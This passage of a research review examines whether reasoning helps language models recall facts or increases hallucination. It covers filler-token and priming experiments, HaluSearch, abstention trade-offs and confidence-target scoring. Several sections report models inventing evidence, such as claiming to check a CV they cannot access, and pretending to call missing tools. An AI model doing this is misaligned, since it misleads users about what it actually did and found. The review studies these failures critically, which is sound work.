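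A simpler experiment also points to recall failures. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them write the rest. On answers of two or more tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. The largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, made fewer errors, but the hint fixed about the same proportion of them.

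The hint reveals some information about the answer, since a token can be a whole word, and "Bobby" rules out most bassists. But the model could also correct most of the same errors without the hint in sampled reasoning, so it had probably already stored the facts. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a fast answer to the Pink Floyd question that begins with "Wish" is very unlikely to end as *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Thinking may help partly by letting the model try out other candidates before it commits to a first word. Sok and colleagues tried out different first letters without knowing the answer, but this helped little because the models still favored their own wrong starts.

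### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They compared the same weights with thinking on and off, using three hybrid models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are made from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

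Their main measure was pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If *c* of *n* samples are right, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that gets a question right in 5 of 100 samples has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 42%. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as *k* grows, because the model without thinking would eventually produce the same answers.

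It often grew instead. Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both tests, and nearly doubled some of the values for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. So thinking produced correct answers that the model almost never reached in 100 direct attempts. But pass@*k* only measures whether a correct answer appears among the samples. A user normally gets one answer, so the system still has to pick out the correct one.

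Splitting questions into steps doesn't seem to be why thinking helps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more on those labeled as multi-step or as needing reasoning. There were few complex questions, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

### Filler text

The content of the thinking may not matter. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, and later tokens can build on the results of earlier ones, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation before it answers.

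To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the improvement was not due only to the model being in thinking mode.

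In one case, the model had to give the year in which Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist, entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. In its thinking, it only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew, with small fluctuations, up to a total input of 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Designers therefore can't assume that thinking longer always improves recall.

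### Related facts

Filler never matched real thinking over the full range of *k*, so the content of the thinking must help. When Gekhman and colleagues read the model's thinking, they found few logical steps but many candidate answers and related facts. They suspected that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve, and called this factual priming.

Another model extracted the facts from each piece of thinking, then removed any that repeated the question or connected it to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining list as background and answered with thinking off. The control replaced the list with a meaningless sentence, repeated to the same length. Gemini did considerably better with the real facts than with the control on both tests. On EntityQuestions, it did as well with the list in its thinking section as with full thinking, and used far fewer tokens.

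As an example, the researchers asked the model, "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without thinking, it answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the line that named Birendra as the tenth king, gave the model the rest of the list, and turned thinking off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

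This case isn't a pure example of priming, because a model that has nine kings in order can count to the next one, which is a form of reasoning. The general result is stronger evidence for priming. The filter left the answer in the list if nothing tied it to the question, which could have given the model a hint. But when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the model still did better with facts than with filler, though by a smaller margin.

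Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to recalled facts. That may be right when the model gets many attempts (large *k*), but it fits their single-attempt scores less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with normal thinking, and 26.2% and 55.4% with filler alone. The filler scores cover the full question sets, while the normal-thinking scores leave out a few questions the researchers dropped from each. So for a user who gets one answer, most of the improvement seems to come without any useful content in the thinking. Perhaps extra computation mainly raises the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, while recalling related facts helps the model find unlikely ones.

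In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model to write out such linking facts, so researchers can trace a right answer to a particular fact. However, their model starts from an incomplete set of retrieved facts.

### False facts along the way

A model that primes itself with its own statements can also mislead itself. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 thinking traces (the text of one round of thinking) for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact by web search. They left out traces with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't settle. They called a remaining trace "clean" if all its facts were correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was false.

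On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces without a false fact ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably cause both false intermediate facts and wrong final answers, so hallucinated traces would end in wrong answers more often even if the false facts had no effect. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces of the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted each question's success rate in hallucinated traces against its rate in clean ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

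If the SimpleQA line passed through zero, a question answered correctly in 50% of clean traces would be answered correctly in 42% of hallucinated ones. The raw figures would imply a drop to 32%, so question difficulty accounts for much of the original gap.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain. A success rate based on as few as ten traces is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope could be somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The checker was also told to count a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, and the researchers checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand. They didn't insert false facts to test their effect, so a model that was already on the wrong track may have produced both the false fact and the wrong answer. It would be surprising if false premises had no effect at all, but these data don't show how large it is.

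A false statement in a model's reasoning doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model states something false while reasoning but answers correctly when asked about the same point separately. Checking steps separately, as Chain-of-Verification does with drafts, could catch such errors.

Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that keeps only traces with correct facts. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of each gain came from keeping the traces that stated any facts. A practical problem with this method is that it needs a web search for every intermediate fact, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer itself.

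### HaluSearch

*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluSearch, which is designed to check a model's sentences as the model writes them. It searches only among sentences that the model itself could write.

A switch model first reads the question and chooses fast or slow mode. Its training labels come from the language model's own direct answers. Questions that it answered correctly get the label "fast", and those it got wrong get "slow". In slow mode, HaluSearch builds a tree with the question at the root and a candidate sentence at each node, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each round has four steps:

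1. The system selects the most promising node.
2. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
3. The model completes each candidate into a full answer five times. A reward model scores these answers for hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (very likely), and their average becomes the candidate's value.
4. The system passes the new values back up the tree and updates the average of every earlier sentence on that path.

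The selection step uses the formula

priority = *V* + *w* √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

where *V* is the node's value, *N* is how often the search has visited it, *N*ₚ is how often it has visited the node above, and *w* is a weight, here 0.4. The second term favors sentences that the search has neglected. As printed, the first term favors high values, which on the scale above would mean more hallucination, so the program presumably reverses the scale. The search ends after 20 rounds or when a complete answer scores well enough.

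The switch model also runs during the tree search, and if the current sentence looks safe, the language model writes one continuation instead of ten. For "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?", one candidate opening was that they weren't easily caught, which treats them as real animals. It scored 3, while another that described them as mythical creatures scored 1. The language model continued from the second opening, added that unicorns weren't real animals, and then switched to fast mode to finish the answer.

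Cheng and colleagues tested HaluSearch with two small models on six sets of questions, and it beat every competing method on all six. The table shows the percentage of right answers on SimpleQA, the hardest set for both models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Best of 20 answers, chosen by a reward model | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| HaluSearch, scored by GPT-4 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
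| HaluSearch, scored by a trained copy of the same model | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Same, with a written critique before the score | 7.9 | 8.5 |

GPT-4 judged the drafts during the search that produced the rise from 3.0% to 8.5%. It has far more knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter model, and its choices between drafts added some of that knowledge to the result. With the models' own scorers, Llama kept most of its gain, but Qwen's shrank from 7 points to 1 or 3. These scorers were also trained on GPT-4's ratings, which it made with the right answers in view. GPT-4 also graded the final answers.

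The competing methods were allowed much less computation than HaluSearch. With ten candidates per round, five completions per candidate and 20 rounds, HaluSearch can generate up to 1,000 draft answers to one question, while the best-of-20 method generates 20. A fair test would have allowed both the same number of drafts.

Using the switch to save time lowered accuracy. On HaluEval-QA, a set of questions for studying hallucination, Llama with its own scorer got 42.6% right when it always used the slow mode, taking 53.3 seconds per question. With the switch set to use the slow mode most sparingly, it got 37.6% right and took 25.4 seconds. Direct answers scored 35.6%, so cutting the time by about half lost 5 of the 7 percentage points that slow thinking had gained.

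Random escalation, the baseline Bouchard uses, would have done at least as well. If a direct answer takes about two seconds, sending a random 46% of questions to the slow mode would also average 25.4 seconds and should get nearly 39% right. The difference is small enough to be noise, and the direct score comes from a separate experiment, but these results show no sign that the switch picked the questions that needed slow thinking. In the published version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism depends on the switch model's ability.

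The paper's title claims less hallucination, but the experiments measured only accuracy. Llama still failed to answer 91.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly after the search, and the results don't separate false answers from refusals.

### Facts that thinking can't supply

Thinking and tree search both choose among text the model could already have written. Cheng and colleagues found that the gains shrank as the trees grew, which they attributed to the limits of the model's knowledge and of the reward model's judgment.

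Training has similar limits. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B to think better about trivia by rewarding right answers. Its score on held-out TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its thinking became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but not visibly better. Often the trained model just reached the right answer sooner.

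Training can also help a model recall stored facts without thinking longer. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers given with no written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, more than step-by-step prompting achieved. The untrained model could usually produce the same facts when given 256 attempts, so the training seems to have made stored answers easier to retrieve rather than added new ones. This method didn't help on SimpleQA either. For a fast-then-slow system, such training could be more useful than a longer slow path, because the fast path would recall more facts and escalate fewer questions.

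These small models may have stored few of the facts that SimpleQA asks for, or stored them too weakly for any of the methods to find. Larger models have more to recover, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's gains on SimpleQA Verified suggest, but they also reach a limit. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 failed to meet the standard for direct knowledge on about 38 of every 100 Wikipedia facts. Thinking recovered 22 of those. GPT-5 had encoded most of the other 16 but couldn't reach them, and it apparently didn't have the remaining four.

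A trigger that detects only that the fast answer is probably wrong can't distinguish these groups. HaluSearch's switch has the same weakness, because its training labels mark a question as "slow" both when the model temporarily failed to recall the fact and when it had never learned it. If the model never learned the fact, the slow path compares drafts that are all wrong and returns one of them, unless it can decline to answer or look the fact up.

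## Whether longer thinking raises or lowers hallucination

Thinking affects both whether a model answers and which answer it gives. It can therefore raise accuracy and also produce more false answers, by leading the model to decline fewer questions. The effect also depends on whether the model goes from no thinking to brief thinking or from brief thinking to long thinking.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA without browsing and found that more thinking first lowered hallucination, then raised it. With almost no thinking, the model answered 82.4% of the questions incorrectly. That share fell to 40.6% at low effort, with about 300 tokens of thinking, then rose by more than 15 percentage points at high effort, with about 3,300 tokens. The apparent effect of thinking on hallucination therefore depends on which effort settings are compared.

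### Thinking on and off

Zhao and colleagues compared five models with and without thinking on 800 SimpleQA questions and all of FRAMES. The table shows results for four of the models as percentages, with the figure without thinking first. The percentage of questions a model declined to answer is 100 minus its percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
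| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 16.1 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6 → 28.6 | 29.1 → 59.3 | 58.3 → 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9 → 51.0 | 25.1 → 34.7 | 58.0 → 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23.0 → 27.8 | 37.5 → 46.0 | 39.5 → 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50.4 → 54.6 | 42.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 7.0 |
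| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 27.4 → 45.6 |

Thinking raised accuracy in almost every case, but it reduced wrong answers in some cases and increased them in others. Including Qwen3-14B, wrong answers fell for three of five models on SimpleQA and four of five on FRAMES.

The last column explains most of the SimpleQA results. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 42 points, but its right answers rose by only 7, so the other 35 points were questions it now declined. Qwen3-8B became slightly less accurate, and its wrong answers fell by 47 points purely because it declined more. By contrast, thinking mostly made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer more often. It attempted 42% of the questions without thinking and 88% with it, and the share of its attempts that were right hardly changed (30% and 33%).

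The improvement is larger on the multi-hop questions in FRAMES. With thinking, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 31 points and its right answers rose by 25. The share of Gemini's attempts that were right rose from 40% to 60%. Its hallucination ratio still rose by almost 10 points, because it had declined more than half of the questions without thinking and attempted more of them with it.

Whether longer thinking is worthwhile for Gemini depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On SimpleQA, thinking raised the share of right answers by 16.0 points and the share of wrong answers by 30.2 points, so it helps overall only if a wrong answer does less than 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On FRAMES, that threshold is about 3.6 times.

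The wording of the prompt may have mattered more than any of this. Zhao and colleagues originally told GPT-5 mini to answer only when sure, but dropped that instruction because the model declined so often. Its hallucination ratio under the original prompt must have been below 20%, which is half its ratio at low effort with the replacement prompt. The replacement prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 didn't mention declining and told the model to use its whole thinking budget, which is an odd instruction for a test of whether thinking helps.

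### Right answers that thinking overturns

A net gain can hide losses on individual questions. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on each TriviaQA question in both thinking and non-thinking modes.

| Model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it |
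|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's share of right answers by about 4 points overall, but the model also got wrong about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking, a loss of 7.5 points. For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model correctly answered Australia without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning in such cases often included phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

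Some of these losses are probably not due to thinking. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so two runs in the same mode would also sometimes disagree. The grader marked every answer either correct or incorrect, so a model that declined to answer after thinking would count as having lost a right answer.

If a switch could always pick the mode that answered correctly, Qwen3-8B would score 63.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.2% for never thinking and 56.4% for always thinking. The switches that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried did slightly worse than always thinking. A classifier that read the question and chose a mode scored 54.9%, and a model trained with AdaptThink's method scored 56.1%.

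### Short and long thinking

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of thinking in 12 models. They set an effort level for some and a token budget for others. For the rest, they appended "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. This last method forces a model to continue past the point where it would normally answer, so it may not represent long thinking in ordinary use.

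More thinking seldom made the models more accurate. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b gained about 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although they wrote three times as much. o4-mini's thinking grew tenfold with almost no change in accuracy. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved consistently. It gained 18 points on FRAMES as its thinking grew from 200 to 610 tokens, then leveled off.

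Wrong answers often became more common when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, they rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 10 for Gemini. Wrong answers fell consistently for only two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one of two thinking lengths but not the other. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an error by thinking longer, it did so by declining to answer. Of the questions on which gpt-oss-20b made new errors when it thought longer, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort. For Gemini, the figure was 76.5%.

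The 95% figure is weaker evidence than the FRAMES results. GPT-OSS-20B got only 3.5% of SimpleQA right in Ma and Hewitt's tests, so it had few right answers to lose, and nearly every new error had to come from a question it had declined. On FRAMES, GPT-5 mini at low effort declined 22% of the questions and got 47% right. More than 70% of its new errors came from the declined questions, whereas about a third would have if the errors had been spread in proportion to the size of the two groups.

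In a fast-then-slow system, a trigger sends the questions the model is unsure about to the slow path. If that path consists only of longer thinking, it may turn a justified "I don't know" into a false answer.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked in which year John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it started out just as unsure and moved from 2008 to 2004 to 2005. It then wrote "We can check his CV", although it had no way to look anything up, and stated that the 2005 list on the association's website included Mylopoulos. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

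Zhao and colleagues call it confirmation bias when a model invents evidence for a guess and then treats that evidence as support. They read such cases by hand and don't report how common the pattern is. It fits the finding by Chegini and colleagues that thinking pushes a model's confidence toward the extremes, even when the model is wrong.

With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini often declined to answer because it ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning. In one case, it was still planning how to find the amount of a bond when it reached the limit. With 512 tokens, it finished and gave a confident wrong answer. Its low hallucination ratio at the smaller budget came from unfinished reasoning, so it doesn't suggest that the model could detect gaps in its knowledge.

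### Training that makes a model think

Developers reported conflicting results when reasoning models first appeared. DeepSeek-R1 did better on SimpleQA than the model it was built from, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than its older reasoning model o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues suggested in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) that the training method explains the difference.

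Training a model to reason at length commonly involves two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates long written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning, and training reinforces attempts that reach a correct answer, usually in math or code. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after each kind of training.

| Training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
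|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on R1's reasoning | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

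All four models with both stages improved on both tests, and nearly all the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained in only one stage hallucinate more, but they measured accuracy, and a less accurate model may just be declining more questions. They count Qwen3-14B among the models that hallucinate more because it answered 5.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 7.8% for its base model. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-14B declined 64% of SimpleQA questions with thinking on, and gave fewer wrong answers than with thinking off.

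Some failed responses contain no answer. In one, DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated an invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space. This kind of repetition occurred in 17.8% of its failed SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for a model trained in both stages. It is a serious defect, but it doesn't give the user a false answer. More rarely, the answer contradicted the thinking. One model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band in its thinking, then named Fred Hager in its answer.

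The companies also used different data and base models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only released models and trained none themselves, so the pattern in the table is suggestive but could have other causes.

Their calibration results are more directly relevant to triggers. They asked each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the model they examined that was trained in both stages, but rose for three models trained in only one stage, in one case from 0.110 to 0.183. A system that escalates when repeated answers disagree would therefore work less well with any of those three as its fast model, at least if it used a fixed threshold.

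### Memorized mistakes

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a response with false statements in its reasoning gets full reward if that answer is correct. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tests whether models learn those false statements. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after considering and rejecting the idea that Everest is in Arizona.

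In one experiment, researchers trained six open models on questions about general knowledge and about a set of stories. For each question, they took one false statement that the model had made while reaching a correct answer and used it as one of four options in a multiple-choice question. They then measured how often the model chose that option before and after the relevant training step. The rate rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

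Retracting a statement made almost no difference. For each of the six models, the rise for statements the model later rejected was within 0.2 points of the rise for the others. Backtracking is useful in math, where the model needs to abandon a wrong path, but here the training reinforced the text of the wrong path along with everything else. The models also became about 7% less likely to abstain on these points.

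The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking a statement from a list is different from producing it without one. But the probability of generating the false statement in response to the question also jumped after the training step and stayed high. The models' reasoning also contained many false statements that could be memorized. A model used to check it flagged between 27% and 55% of the sentences as containing a false fact.

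### Rewarding factual reasoning

Several groups have changed the reward to address such problems. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite one method that rewards precision, detail and relevance in long answers, and another that checks the reasoning step by step. Their own method, MARGO, compares answers produced after thinking with direct answers during training.

For each question, the model writes six responses with thinking and two without. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. As in ordinary GRPO, training then compares each response with the average of its group. Suppose the model is right half the time with thinking and 90% of the time without. The average reward is 0 for the thinking responses and 0.8 for the direct ones, or 0.2 for the whole group. A right answer reached by thinking is then 0.8 above average and a wrong one is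 1.2 below, whereas each would be 1.0 from the average in a group of thinking responses alone. Training therefore discourages thinking on questions where it lowers accuracy and encourages it where it raises accuracy.

Training with this method raised average accuracy over six tests from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary GRPO on the same questions reached 23.3% and 27.9%. The 4B model also overturned fewer of its correct direct answers on the three tests where the researchers checked. However, the method needs carefully chosen questions. When the questions were picked at random from TriviaQA, the 4B model did no better than before training.

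Like AdaptThink and Thinkless, MARGO scores "I don't know" as badly as a false answer, so it can't teach a model to decline.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests should remove the incentive to guess by stating a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

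*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. At a target of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2.

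The same conversion turns Gemini's break-even penalty of 0.53 on SimpleQA into a target of about 35%, so its answers with thinking score higher than its direct answers only at targets below that. On FRAMES, its answers with thinking score higher at any target up to about 78%. Gemini gave all these answers without being told of a penalty.

Some national exams have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the tests developers already compete on should adopt this practice. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model can score best under one penalty and a bolder model under another. Stating it allows one model to score best under all of them by adjusting to each. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates under different penalties.

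The proposal assumes that models can follow such a rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested this on 11 frontier models with math, medical and science questions, using penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The paper calls the behavior it found "penalty-blind". A model may also decline more often after reading a rule without applying the threshold that the rule implies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tries to distinguish the two in open models by stating the same rule in several ways, including as a confidence threshold and as a point penalty, and by asking the models for their confidence.

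Models can also be trained, rather than instructed, to abstain when they are unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes methods that give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). One, TruthRL, sets *λ* to 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states. That would be convenient for a fast-then-slow system, because the same model could decline readily when asked about drug doses and guess freely in a quiz.

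Longer thinking doesn't give the model new facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination altogether by answering only from a fixed database and a calculator, and writing "I don't know" to everything else. The hard part is avoiding hallucination without declining more often than necessary.

### Invented tools and misread images

When gpt-oss-20b wrote that it could check a CV, it was pretending to have a tool. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how often models do this. They wrote requests that a model can fulfill only with a particular tool, such as one that reports the current time in a given village, and then withheld the tool. In one test, the model had no tools at all. In the other, it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both is to say that the request can't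 be met. With 296 requests per test, the models instead invented or misused a tool in the following percentages of cases:

| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary version | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on R1's reasoning | 74.3 | 78.7 |

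Turning thinking on raised all four Qwen3 figures, but two of the increases are small enough to be chance. One of these, from 4.1% to 5.4%, is a difference of four requests. The 21-point rise for Qwen3-8B is far too large to be chance, but part of it could come from the second test's prompt for reasoning models, which told them to think and then call functions.

Training produced much larger effects. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, once with thinking before each call and once without. They kept the data and the reward the same.

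| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tools | One irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, further trained to admit that a tool is missing | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

When the model had to think during training, it learned far more but also invented tools far more often. Even training on grade-school math, which involved no tools, increased the number of invented tools. In the abstract of the conference version, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) call the relationship causal, but in the longer text they mostly write that the two are "associated". "Causal" seems fair for this model and training method, because the two runs differed only in whether the model had to think. But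 because the model that thought also learned more from its training, the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of using tools more readily.

The last two rows matter to anyone who builds a slow path around a search tool. An explicit instruction barely helped. Further training helped more, but it erased almost half of the gain in tool use, and the model still invented a tool in more than half of the cases. A system shouldn't rely on the model to report that a search engine is down. The surrounding program can check whether a search took place.

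Zhao and colleagues report that *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, found that long reasoning about images often increased hallucination because the models drifted away from the contents of the picture. A model reads its own text as well as the image, so the longer it writes, the more it may rely on its earlier description.

### Scores of current models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. For newer models, the best source on false answers is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score (right minus wrong answers) of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

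Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 therefore means that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. It didn't get 32% of the questions right, so those wrong answers give it a hallucination rate among misses of about 69% (22 out of 32).

Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon didn't get right, it answered only 11% incorrectly. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined nearly all the rest. Fable 5.1 therefore gives about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good.

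*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the older Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the original questions right with an 88% hallucination rate, which works out to wrong answers on about 40% of all questions. On a harder version of the test, Carbon gives about an eighth as many wrong answers, but its accuracy is only a few points higher, so most of the improvement must come from declining to answer.

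These models differ in size and training as well as in how they think, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of thinking. Comparing one model at two effort levels is a better test. On the original version of the test, Jackson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 got 60% right with a net score of 35 at its second-highest effort setting, and 61% right with a net score of 37 at its highest. Its wrong answers therefore fell only from about 25% to 24%. On the revised test, the same change raised Fable 5.1's accuracy by one percentage point. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up.

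Some of the answers credited to Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's (2026) tests came from the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system can pass messages flagged by its safety filters to another model. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the full set of tests, mostly on scientific questions.

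## Slow reasoning with retrieval: planning, searching and weighing evidence

When slow reasoning includes search, the model can find facts it never stored, which longer thinking alone can't supply. But each search adds steps that can fail. The model may search for the wrong thing, retrieve an irrelevant page, or misread what it finds.

### One question through the loop

To answer "What is the current age of the youngest grandmaster of chess?", a system needs to identify the player, find their birth date and subtract it from today's date. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) gave this question to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on January 7, 2026. Without search, the model went back and forth between players such as Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin for more than four minutes, then reached its length limit without answering.

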